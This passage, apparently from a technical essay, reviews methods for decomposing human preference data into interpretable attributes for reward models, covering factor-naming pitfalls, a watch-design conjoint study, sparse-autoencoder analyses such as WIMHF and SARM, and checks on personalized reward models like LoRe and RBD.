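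The model's predictions depend on the utility differences only through their sum $S$ and spread $D$. With two objectives, a sum of 4 and a spread of $\sqrt2$ imply differences of 3 and 1, but not which objective has which difference. With three objectives, many more combinations share the same sum and spread. For example, an answer that is 3 better on correctness and equal on brevity and warmth has the same sum and spread as one that is 2 better on correctness, 2 better on brevity and 1 worse on warmth. The rater faces a trade-off only in the second case, but the model predicts the same responses in both.

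The same substitution works for a whole dataset at once. Every probability stays the same if we replace the three objectives with three blends, each of which adds two-thirds of one objective to two-thirds of another and subtracts one-third of the remaining one. Drago and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many such replacements with three or more objectives, but that with two, the only one is to swap them.

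The result for two objectives holds only for a fixed value of $\gamma$. Doubling the gap between the objectives and halving $\gamma$ changes no probability, so the rater's responses are equally consistent with differences of 3 and 1, where the option is better on both objectives, and differences of 4 and 0, where it is better on only one.

The sum of the objectives is always identified, so a system that weights all objectives equally can rely on the learned reward. But a user who asks for more warmth may get more of a blend of objectives instead. Drago and colleagues' proof applies to their model, which treats all objectives alike and assumes one overall question per pair. Asking about each objective separately, as the HelpSteer2 project did, would determine the axes unless a halo effect blended the objectives again.

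### Choosing and checking the names

Tom Swift's later work shows how factor names can mislead. He adds nine measurements, such as hardness and melting point, and finds five components that he calls "impressiveness", "cohesiveness", "intensity", "transference" and "length". "Impressiveness" has high loadings for cross-sectional area and all six measurements that made up "compactness" in his first analysis, so he has given two names to almost the same factor. Psychologists call this the jangle fallacy. He also commits the jingle fallacy, which is using one name for different things. "Intensity" meant density and cost per pound in the first analysis but now also includes molecular weight and low specific heat. Swift uses "shortness" and "length" for nearly the same factor, which is possible because the sign of an axis is arbitrary, but readers would think the two were opposites.

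Analysts can avoid some of these mistakes by first describing the model in terms that don't depend on the axes. Cui and Xu (2026) do this when they compare models of yes-or-no responses in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*. For each pair of items, they multiply the items' loadings on each factor and add the products. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, rotation doesn't change this sum. They prove that even these sums are almost never exactly identified when the distribution of people's tastes is unknown, but the ambiguity shrinks very fast as the number of items grows.

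For a latent basis of human preferences, a sensible procedure would be:

1. Report the predictions first, including which pairs of answers divide raters most. To compare two raters, correlate their predicted utilities over the same set of answers instead of comparing their weights. The weights of Raters A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the analyst halves everyone's warmth scores and doubles the weights to compensate, the similarity falls to zero, although no prediction changes.
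2. State which rule chose the axes, then try another rule and several random starting points, because a rotation criterion can have more than one local optimum. If a dimension appears under only one rule, its name describes the rule as much as the raters.
3. Write down the expected dimensions before looking at the results, as Armstrong recommends, and then choose names using all the loadings. Swift's cutoff of 0.70 hid the fact that weight also had a loading of about 0.5 on "intensity".
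4. Test each name on pairs of answers that differ only in the named quality. The scores should change on that dimension and hardly at all on the others. It helps to have several models write these answers, since a direction in a network can shift with the model that wrote the examples.
5. Before concluding that two studies found the same factor, score the same answers with both models and correlate the results. A moderately high correlation isn't enough. In the balanced set of four answers, general quality has a correlation of 0.71 with correctness, which might tempt an analyst to call it "accuracy", but it has the same correlation with warmth.

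## Learning the attributes from text or images and then naming them

An analyst can also combine the two approaches. A model learns the dimensions, and the analyst names each one, checks the names, and then uses the dimensions as attributes in an ordinary conjoint analysis. Marketing researchers have done this with pictures of products, and AI researchers have done it with pairs of chatbot answers.

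### Attributes from pictures of watches

Visual style is hard to break into attributes by hand because people often know which of two watches they prefer without being able to explain why. In *Generative Interpretable Visual Design*, Sisodia, Burnap and Kumar (2024) used a neural network to find the attributes in 6,187 images of watches from Christie's auctions.

Their network is a variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses each image into 20 numbers, and a decoder tries to redraw the image from them. Training minimizes

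$$R + I + \beta\,T + D + \delta\,S$$

- $R$ is the error in the redrawn image.
- $I$ is the amount of information that the numbers hold about the image. Penalizing it discourages the network from storing irrelevant detail.
- $T$ measures how strongly the 20 numbers depend on each other, and is zero if they are independent.
- $D$ measures how far each number's distribution departs from a standard normal curve. It leads the network to switch off numbers it doesn't need.
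- $S$ is the error in predicting known facts about the watch, such as its brand, from the numbers.

The last term is there because images alone can't determine the attributes. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that infinitely many blends of the true attributes would explain the images equally well, much as rotated factors fit the same data equally well. Researchers usually avoid this problem by labeling images with their true attributes, but here those were unknown. Sisodia and colleagues used facts from the auction records instead, assuming that watches of the same brand or period tend to look alike.

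The researchers compared versions of the network by training each one from ten random starting points and measuring how well the attributes from different runs matched, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best version, which predicted brand, period and type of movement, scored 0.398. A version trained without such facts scored 0.131, and one that predicted material, movement and price scored 0.078.

The choice of facts may not fully explain the results. In the paper's appendix, every version with a $\beta$ of 36 or more scored at least 0.18, and every version with a $\beta$ of 22 or less scored at most 0.14. The best $\beta$ for the network without auction facts was 18, so a heavy penalty on dependence probably isn't enough on its own, if the search also included penalties that heavy.

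In the best version, only six of the 20 numbers visibly changed the image. The researchers named these six dial color, dial size, dial shape, strap color, rim color and knob size.

### Checking the names and running the survey

To check the names, Sisodia and colleagues showed 99 people rows of generated watches in which only one of the six numbers changed, and asked which part of the watch was changing. Agreement ranged from 70 percent for knob size to 88 percent for strap color. The average is 80 percent, although the paper's text gives 86. A labeled diagram of a watch made it easier for respondents to agree on names. Without the auction facts, agreement was about the same for dial color, dial size and strap color. It was much lower for the other three, such as dial shape, where it was 49 percent instead of 87.

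A second survey asked 300 people which of two pairs of watches looked more alike, to check the sizes of the network's numbers. Their answers matched the numbers 85 percent of the time.

The decoder can draw a watch for any values of the six attributes, which is what a conjoint study needs. Three levels per attribute gave 729 designs. After excluding inattentive and inconsistent respondents, among others, the researchers had 253 people, who each chose one watch from each of 15 pairs. They estimated individual part-worths with hierarchical Bayes. Strap color had by far the largest average weight (1.7 in absolute value), followed by rim color (0.6). Dial shape averaged 0.02, which could mean that people don't care about it or that their opposing preferences cancel out.

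The hierarchical Bayes model predicted 71.6 percent of held-out choices, compared with 68.3 percent for a large pretrained image network. But it also estimated each person's tastes from their other choices, while the only personal information given to the image network was characteristics such as age and income. A small network given those characteristics and the six attributes reached 67.5 percent, so the attributes predicted choices about as well as the full image did. However, the decoder had generated every watch in the survey from those six attributes, so the test can't show whether buyers of real watches care about something the attributes leave out, such as details too fine for 128-by-128-pixel images.

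Finally, Sisodia and colleagues generated a new watch for each of two groups, affluent women and less affluent men. They call these designs "ideal points", but utility in a vector model keeps rising in the preferred direction, so they had to limit each design's distance from the origin. They moved in the direction of the group's average part-worths until the design was as far from the origin as ten popular designs were on average. The model predicted that the new watches would win 20.9 and 24.8 percent of choices against those ten, compared with 9.1 percent under an equal split. Nobody made these choices, and the method favors the new designs, because no other design at that distance has a higher average utility for the group.

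The same network found three attributes in pictures of sneakers: the color of the upper, the color of the sole, and whether the shoe was high-topped. For sneakers, price was the most useful fact to predict, and predicting brand was worse than predicting nothing. An analyst therefore has to find out which facts help for each new product.

### Sparse autoencoders

For text, researchers more often use a sparse autoencoder. It takes an embedding $e$ and rebuilds it as a sum of learned directions:

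$$\hat e = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, $z_j$ is how strongly the feature is active in this text, and $b$ is a constant. Training brings $\hat e$ close to $e$ while allowing only a few nonzero $z_j$.

This limit favors features that often occur alone. Suppose most pairs of answers differ in either correctness or warmth, but not both. A sparse autoencoder with one feature for correctness and another for warmth can describe each of these pairs with a single active feature. Features for "general quality" and "accuracy over warmth" would both have to be active every time, so the autoencoder would learn correctness and warmth instead. If most pairs differ in both qualities, the limit no longer favors correctness and warmth.

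### What's In My Human Feedback?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder to find out what a preference dataset contains. Their method, WIMHF, works like this:

1. Compute an embedding of each answer in a pair and subtract one from the other. The prompt isn't included.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on these differences, with about four features active per pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value that B does.
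3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is very active, and ask it to describe how the answers differ. Repeat this with other examples to get five candidate descriptions.
4. Test each description on 300 new pairs. A second language model, which sees only the description and the answers, decides whether it fits A better, B better or neither. The correlation between these verdicts and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Keep the best description, and drop the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant.
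5. Estimate how each remaining feature relates to people's choices, with the difference in length, $\ell$, held constant:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

People's choices enter only in the last step. That was nearly true of the principal components that Luo and colleagues computed from embedding differences, but such components are much harder to name. Movva and colleagues found that an average of 19.6 of 32 features from the sparse autoencoder passed the fidelity test, compared with 4.9 when they used principal components instead.

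They applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. Embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right, so the method mostly cannot capture correctness, the most important attribute in the running example.

The table compares the features' predictions with those of a reward model trained on the same data, for the five datasets the researchers analyze most closely. LMArena is a website where visitors vote on chatbot answers, and HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. An AUC of 0.5 means the predictions are no better than chance.

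| | AUC, sparse features | AUC, reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67 percent. In HH-RLHF, the features miss most of what the reward model uses to predict choices. This may be partly because the features leave out the prompt. A refusal is a good answer to some requests in that dataset and a bad answer to others, but the regression gives it a single weight.

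Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4 percent of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four most active features. The figure was 33.3 percent for four random inactive features, so many feature descriptions are broad enough to match by chance. The judge's instructions, as given in the first version of *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), required only that the explanation and the feature share a topic. Praise for an answer's discussion of AI would therefore match the feature "does not discuss AI". The test supports the choice of topics but not the direction of the preferences.

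### What a dataset can measure and what its raters express

Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the two answers in a pair often differ on the relevant feature, and expressed if that feature predicts which answer people choose. Conjoint analysts would call measurability a property of the design and expression a result.

PRISM and Community Alignment can measure very different things, although participants in both were given the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 language models and differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt, with instructions to reflect diverse values. These answers are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, such as whether they emphasize the environment or recommend luxury options. PRISM therefore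 can't reveal much about how people weigh the environment against luxury, however many ratings it contains. Dataset builders can check which differences the answers contain before paying any raters, because the first four steps need only the answers.

The next table gives some of the expressed preferences as changes in an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
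|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Uses paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes environmental sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |

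Many measurable features don't predict choices. On LMArena, 22 features had acceptable descriptions, but only seven had a statistically significant relationship with votes. Preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes make an answer more likely to be chosen on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF, so a builder who merges these datasets trains on contradictory preferences.

Someone who disagrees with an expressed preference can correct it. On LMArena, the refusal feature was most active in pairs where one chatbot had refused a harmful request and the other had complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs with the largest values for this feature and trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent (guessing would give 25 percent), and its other abilities didn't measurably change. The correction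 replaces voters' preferences with the researchers' judgment, but the researchers can at least list which votes they overruled.

### Weights for individual raters

Community Alignment records which rater made each choice, and many raters made hundreds. Movva and colleagues used these data to find the features on which raters differ most. They fitted a separate regression for each rater and feature, then assumed, as in hierarchical Bayes, that the raters' weights $\beta_{j,a}$ on feature $j$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$.

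Raters disagreed most about whether they preferred paragraphs over lists, with a mean preference for paragraphs of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. No other feature had a standard deviation above 0.22. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 percent of raters prefer paragraphs, but this figure depends on the assumed distribution of preferences. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation has about 19 percent of its area above zero, whether or not raters' actual preferences are normally distributed. The ranking of features by disagreement is better supported, since the rankings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.77.

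They then tested whether individual weights improve predictions. They took the starting weights from a shared model fitted to raters with fewer than 100 judgments. For each of the other raters, they adjusted only the weight on paragraphs, using up to 16 conversations and a penalty for moving far from the shared value. With 16 conversations, AUC on the rater's remaining choices rose by 1.1 percent. When only a few conversations were available, picking those whose answers differed most in format helped.

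This is a small gain, and other attempts to give raters their own weights have produced none. Named features let a builder choose which ones to personalize. A chatbot could adapt its formatting to each user without also adapting its politics, which is hard to guarantee with the unlabeled basis rewards of LoRe or PReF.

### Principles written by a language model

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Arduin Findeis and colleagues published in 2025, doesn't use embeddings. It gives a language model individual pairs with people's choices and prompts it for principles that would explain the choices, such as "prefer the more specific answer". It then groups similar principles, tests them on the data and keeps a short list. Because it starts from the choices, it can't show what a dataset can measure.

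Movva and colleagues took the top ten features or principles from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of the 50 WIMHF features predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. With both sets in one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant. The principles tended to be general, and on LMArena they missed both the preference for Markdown formatting and the dislike of refusals. But on a Chinese safety dataset, eight principles and four features remained significant in the joint regression. Since each method finds some things the other misses, a builder could reasonably use both.

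### Reward models built on sparse features

WIMHF describes a dataset, so a reward model trained on that dataset may still rely on something else. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the features inside the reward model. Their method, SARM, first trains a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a language model, using the state of the network at the end of each sentence. They then remove the later layers and compute the reward directly from the features:

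$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The reward model from Zhang and colleagues uses the conjoint formula with learned attributes. Their largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, while a conventional model trained on data from the same source scored 71.8. When they replaced the sparse autoencoder's encoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the sparse features helped beyond adding capacity.

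A developer can change what SARM rewards by editing a single weight. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, which raised the scores of good answers to safety questions and barely affected other scores. The formula guarantees part of this result, since changing $w_i$ has no effect on answers where $z_i$ is zero. The experiment also shows that the feature is mostly active on the answers its description implies.

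One weakness is that reward training keeps changing the layers below the sparse autoencoder while its encoder stays fixed, so a feature can come to respond to different things than it did at first. Zhang and colleagues describe the features after this training, which avoids outdated names, but the features may be less distinct than before.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) leave the language model unchanged. They select 128 features that are more often active in preferred answers and 128 that are more often active in rejected ones, measure how far each answer points in the direction of each feature, and train a small network on these measurements. With only 1,000 labeled examples, SparseRM beat most of the larger reward models they compared it with. But the small network can combine the features in complicated ways, so no single weight shows how much a feature matters.

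### What a faithful description leaves out

A description can pass WIMHF's fidelity test and still miss most of what activates its feature. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, which is equivalent to 3 percent of the variance in the feature's values. The average fidelity was 0.33, or 11 percent of the variance. Even a perfect description couldn't reach 1, because the judge only answers "A", "B" or "neither" while the feature varies continuously. But with correlations this low, the feature may also respond to things the description omits.

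In SARM, Zhang and colleagues describe one feature with a positive weight as "ethical considerations". The sentences that activate it include a warning about giving out sensitive information and a routine invitation to ask more questions. If such closing phrases activate it often, the reward model is partly rewarding politeness through a feature labeled as ethics. Another feature, "derogatory and offensive", activates on a mild joke set in a bar and on advice about living under an alias. A builder who relied on the names and doubled both weights would change the scores of many answers that have nothing to do with ethics or insults.

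Movva and colleagues recommend treating a feature's description as a starting point and reading examples across the whole range of the feature's values. Examples with moderate values are particularly useful, because the language model writes the description from only the most extreme ones.

### Other embeddings and other numbers of features

If the features reflect real differences between answers, using another embedding model or random starting point should produce similar features. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with a second embedding model and with a different starting point, and matched each feature to the one with the most similar description in the other run. Most of the matches they show look close. One is doubtful because it pairs a feature for withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act with one for giving a brief, vague response.

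This is a weak test because every feature has a nearest match, even if that match is poor. Sisodia and colleagues used a stricter test for the watches, comparing the attributes' values across runs instead of their names. The stricter test would be easy to apply to text, since both runs assign a value to every pair of answers. If a feature is the same in both runs, its two sets of values should correlate strongly.

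The number of features depends partly on how finely the analyst chooses to divide the differences between answers. Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 features, and found that using more than 32 didn't improve predictions. On Community Alignment, however, going from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described features from 24 to 72, so the smaller model's 24 features don't cover all the ways the answers differ. Similarly, Cao and colleagues could use either a single attribute for correctness or 11.

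### Features that predict choices without causing them

In Community Alignment, raters reject answers that emphasize sustainability far more often than they choose them, even though three-quarters of the raters describe themselves as politically center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that the model had been instructed to express diverse values, so it brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it, which is a simpler explanation than hostility to the environment. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, for example, the rejected answer recommended renting or buying secondhand to be eco-friendly.

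The omitted attribute here is relevance. In the earlier example it was correctness, and omitting it gave brevity a negative part-worth even though the raters liked brevity. A reward model trained on these pairs could then penalize sustainability even when a user asks how to reduce emissions.

WIMHF controls only for length, so any other attribute that correlates with a feature can distort its weight. Movva and colleagues state that their features may not cause people's votes, but that a model can learn from them either way. Their experiment with reversed votes confirms that the refusal pairs affect what a reward model learns, but not why people voted as they did.

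To find the cause, researchers have to vary the feature themselves. Sisodia and colleagues did this by creating watch images with chosen levels of each attribute, so strap color wasn't correlated with brand or price as it is in an auction catalog. Respondents could still infer that a gold-colored rim meant an expensive watch, but no hidden difference between the products could affect their choices. For text, a language model could write versions of an answer with and without the mention of sustainability, keeping everything else the same. Raters would then compare the two versions on prompts where the topic is relevant and on prompts where it isn't.

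## Testing whether a decomposition holds up

Features with clear names may still reveal little about what people want. Researchers can check a decomposition by using it to predict choices left out of the fitting, comparing it with a simpler model, planting known preferences in the data, refitting it, and applying it to new people. Each check can reveal errors that the others don't.

### Held-out prompts and held-out people

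In Community Alignment, a rater picks the best of four answers, which gives three pairs with the same winner. If two of these pairs are in the training data and the third is in the test data, a network can predict the third just by memorizing which answer won. So researchers have to hold out whole prompts, with all their answers.

Holding out people is a different test, since a model that predicts familiar raters well can still fail on new ones. It also needs many raters. If $m$ raters each make $n$ choices, the variance of the measured accuracy is

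$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)$$

where $W$ is the variance of a single result (right or wrong) for one rater and $B$ is the variance in accuracy between raters. Suppose accuracy varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so $B$ is 0.01, and $W$ is 0.22. With 10,000 choices from 10 raters, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. With 10,000 choices from 1,000 raters, it is 0.6 points. More choices from the same 10 raters would hardly help, because $B/m$ stays the same.

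*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound of this form on the gap between a model's training error and its true error. For a fixed number of judgments, the bound is smallest when every judgment comes from a different rater. But a single judgment gives very little information about a rater's own weights, so a dataset for personalization also needs some raters who make many judgments.

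### A contest between maps of shopping centers

Marketing researchers were already testing rival decompositions against each other in the 1970s. In 1979, John Hauser and Frank Koppelman compared three ways to draw a perceptual map, which places products close together if customers see them as similar. They mapped shopping centers. Factor analysis extracts underlying dimensions from shoppers' ratings of the centers on a list of attributes. Discriminant analysis uses the same ratings to find the combinations of attributes that best distinguish the centers. Similarity scaling uses judgments of how alike the centers are, without a list of attributes.

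Hauser and Koppelman judged the maps by how well they predicted shoppers' preferences and how easy they were to interpret and to produce. They favored factor analysis on all three counts, and a technical note by the marketing software company DecisionPro still cites their recommendation. A likely reason, given in *Multidimensional Scaling and Cluster Analysis* (2017), is that factor analysis uses differences between people's perceptions as well as between the products.

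Suppose half the shoppers live near shopping center A and rate its convenience 5 and center B's 1, while the other half live near B and give the opposite ratings. Both centers average 3, so discriminant analysis finds no difference in convenience and drops it. Yet convenience may determine where every one of these shoppers goes. Factor analysis can keep it because the individual ratings vary a lot. Discriminant analysis also finds at most one fewer dimension than there are products, so at most two for three centers.

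The result doesn't show which method is best in general. It concerns one kind of product, and factor analysis could only find dimensions behind the attributes on the researchers' list, whereas similarity judgments might reveal a dimension that nobody had thought to ask about. The comparison also covered only descriptions of how people see the options, and a preference model must include how much weight each person gives to what they see.

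### An error that held-out choices missed

Held-out choices can't reveal a flaw that the training and test data share. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in the code that Bose and colleagues released for LoRe, a method that scores answers with each person's own mix of shared basis rewards. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected answers in the language model's input. The model could therefore pick the winner from the punctuation alone.

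With this error, held-out accuracy was about 98 percent. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers the same way, accuracy fell to about 59 percent, no better than the pretrained reward model that LoRe starts from. The error had also made all the basis rewards converge on the direction that detected the brackets.

Bose and colleagues had published a much lower figure for new raters on PRISM, 71.0 percent. But according to Eldagla and colleagues, correspondence with the LoRe researchers indicates that the error affected the published results too, so LoRe's reported advantage over a pooled model is in doubt. The code also had a second error. It was supposed to keep the basis rewards close to the pretrained model's scoring direction, but it used a column of numbers from an unrelated internal layer in place of that direction.

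Accuracy of 98 percent in predicting subjective choices should arouse suspicion, since people often disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. A simple safeguard is to train a small model on something that shouldn't matter, such as the first character of each answer, and check that it predicts the choices no better than chance.

### One direction for everybody

A personalized model can also beat a standard reward model without having learned anything about individuals, because training it on a new dataset teaches it what that dataset's raters like on average. Eldagla and colleagues built their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), to separate the two. As in LoRe, a matrix $V$ turns the embedding $e$ of an answer into a few basis rewards, but each rater's weights now have two parts:

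$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top} V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

All raters share the weights $\bar w$, and $\delta_u$ is rater $u$'s deviation from them. Suppose the shared weights on correctness, brevity and warmth are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Weights can be negative, so a rater who differs only in disliking warmth might have a deviation of 0, 0 and −2.0, which gives warmth a weight of −1.0. Training penalizes large values of $V\bar w$ and $V\delta_u$ separately. Rotating the basis doesn't change the shared direction $V\bar w$, so researchers can study it without choosing a set of axes.

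The main test used 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment, each of whom had compared at least 50 pairs, typically about 225. Eldagla and colleagues held out whole conversation turns. The pretrained reward model predicted 64.0 percent of the held-out choices, RBD 67.0 percent and the corrected version of LoRe 60.8 percent. LoRe fitted 99.5 percent of its training choices, so it had mostly memorized them.

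They then set every $\delta_u$ to zero. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, while the standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 points. The personal terms therefore added nothing measurable, and the whole gain of 3 points came from the shared direction.

The penalty on the personal terms doesn't explain this, because removing it didn't help. A shortage of data doesn't seem to be the reason either, since the personal terms didn't help even for the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs. In another test, the researchers fitted the model to 140 raters and adapted it to each of the other 60. The shared direction alone predicted 66.6 percent of the new raters' choices. The adapted model predicted 65.4 percent with five pairs per rater and 66.1 percent with 50.

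The size of the shared direction's own improvement over the pretrained model is less certain. In a separate fit to the same 200 raters, the shared direction scored 70.5 percent and the pretrained model 63.6, a gain of 7 points instead of 3. In that comparison, the best single direction from an ordinary logistic regression reached only 64.9 percent. The personal terms may have helped during training by absorbing some of the disagreement that would otherwise distort the shared direction, or the two fits may have had different penalties. Refitting the model without personal terms, but with the same penalty on the shared direction, could distinguish these explanations, whereas setting $\delta_u$ to zero after training can't.

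### Planting preferences to find

If a method finds no personal preferences, there may be none, or the method may be unable to detect them. Researchers can at least partly rule out the second possibility by planting preferences in the data and checking whether the method finds them. Marketing researchers have long tested their methods this way. *Further Beyond Conjoint Measurement* used artificial data to compare methods that treat rankings as ordinary measurements with methods that use only the order. It found that methods treating rankings as measurements did very well even when the data contained only rankings.

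Eldagla and colleagues ran two such tests. In the first, they created 60 artificial raters who each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and had them judge the same pool of 1,200 answers. In the second, they added a difference along one direction to the real PRISM embeddings, and had half the raters like that difference and the other half dislike it. The table compares a single direction for all raters with a separate direction for each rater.

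| Data | Accuracy, one direction | Accuracy, each rater's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial raters | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| PRISM, planted preference | 57.3% | 87.7% |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 57.3% | 54.2% |

The method can find strong personal preferences, even with PRISM's roughly 15 pairs per rater. However, the preferences planted to test it were very strong. The weakest one in the PRISM test was half as long as a typical embedding difference. These embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so a typical difference's component along a random direction is only 1/64 of its length, and the planted component was 32 times as large.

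The artificial raters were also simpler than their ten-concept design suggests. With a single basis reward, RBD can only vary the strength or sign of one direction across raters, yet it predicted 89 percent of their choices. The raters therefore fell largely into two opposing camps, which are much easier to find than many small differences in taste. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings represent differently. Repeating the tests with progressively weaker planted signals would show how small a difference the method can detect.

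Barreto and colleagues built a more varied set of preferences into artificial raters. They calculated 13 features of each answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and gave each rater a like or dislike for every feature, which allows 8,192 kinds of rater. Their model had to learn its own features from the raters' choices, without access to the original 13. With 32 learned features and ten choices from each of 500 new raters, it correctly predicted about 70 percent of their other choices.

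They also trained a model on choices that weren't labeled by rater, then adjusted its last layer for each new rater. This worked no better than a model without personalization. The features learned from pooled choices apparently didn't capture what these raters disagreed about. A builder who wants to personalize a reward model should therefore record who made each choice from the start.

These raters never made mistakes and cared equally about all 13 features, which real people don't. Barreto and colleagues therefore also used existing reward models as stand-ins for groups of people. Their model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, they had first removed all the examples on which at most two of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, which makes disagreement look more common than it is.

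### Why another study found a gain

On the same Community Alignment data, Movva and colleagues found that personal weights did help, raising AUC by up to 1.1 percent. That corresponds to roughly half to one percentage point of accuracy. The main RBD test was precise enough to detect a gain of that size, but the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Movva and colleagues | Eldagla and colleagues, main test |
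|---|---|---|
| Personal weights per rater | 1, on paragraphs versus lists | 1 to 20, on learned basis rewards |
| Raters tested | At least 100 judgments each | At least 50 pairs each |
| Shared model fitted to | Raters with fewer than 100 judgments | The raters tested |
| Training data per rater | Up to 16 conversations | About 135 pairs |
| Penalty on personal weights | Set by how much raters differ on this feature | The same for all directions |

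Too little data is an unlikely explanation, because Eldagla and colleagues had plenty for each rater. The penalty could matter more. Raters differ about twice as much on paragraphs as on any other feature that Movva and colleagues measured. If a single penalty applies to all directions, making it weak enough to fit these differences also lets the model fit noise in the other directions. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting only the weight on paragraphs. They had chosen this feature using data from some of the raters they later tested. That probably matters little, because their estimates of how much raters differ on each feature were similar in two separate halves of the raters.

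Movva and colleagues used a general text embedding, whereas Eldagla and colleagues used the internal state of a reward model as their embedding. Training a reward model on pooled preferences may weaken the features on which people disagree, as it seems to have done in Barreto and colleagues' experiment.

The raters may be the most important difference. The busy raters whom Movva and colleagues tested may mind paragraphs less on average than the people whose ratings produced the shared model. If so, adjusting the weight for each busy rater will improve predictions even if they all agree with each other, because it corrects the shared weight for a new group. One new weight for all the busy raters would then do just as well.

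I think both results are probably right, and that people differ in how much they like lists, but too little for many personal weights to improve a model. A test could add a single personal weight on paragraphs to RBD's shared direction, for the same 200 raters. It should also include a version that gives each rater someone else's weight.

### Giving people somebody else's weights

If a model has learned something about individuals, its predictions should get worse when we swap weights between raters. For Eldagla and colleagues' artificial raters, predictions were 40 percentage points more accurate with a rater's own direction than with another rater's, averaged over four runs. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero.

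*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) applies this check to several personalized reward models, including LoRe, PReF, PAL and the variational method of Poddar and colleagues. A chatbot wrote 64 explanations of why a product or place suited a particular user, and each method picked one. The score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence in the chosen explanation also appears in one based on the user's review. The comparison also includes GPO, a network that reads a user's labeled examples, and a language model that judged the explanations without a learned description of the user.

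| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Variational method | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| General judge | 0.203 | 0.168 | 0.138 |

The five personalized methods in the table all beat the general judge, while a sixth, SynthesizeMe, which gives the judge a written description of the user, did about as well as the judge alone. But when Ma and colleagues gave each user another user's fitted weights or examples, the trained methods' scores changed by at most 0.0008. The gap between the variational method and LoRe on Amazon is about 15 times that. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how well each method learned what these explanations usually look like, and is weak evidence of how well it learned individual tastes.

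The methods had little opportunity to personalize in this test because the chatbot had already seen the user's profile when it wrote the explanations. Ma and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, rather than people's choices between explanations, to create both the training labels and the final scores. The same methods might do better on answers that differ in ways people disagree about.

### Refitting with new seeds and new people

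Training starts from random numbers, so a decomposition should come out much the same when researchers change the random seed. Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared directions from ten seeds, using 941 raters. The average cosine similarity between the directions was 0.82 after 1,500 training steps and 0.9999 after 10,000, so the early disagreement came from stopping training too soon, not from the existence of several different solutions. Accuracy rose only from 68.0 to 68.1 percent, so the problem could not have been detected from accuracy alone.

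Agreement between seeds shows only that repeated fits to the same data give the same answer. Fitting the model to different raters is a harder test. When Eldagla and colleagues split the 941 raters into two halves and fitted a shared direction to each, the cosine similarity between the two directions fell to 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. The direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for that half's own direction.

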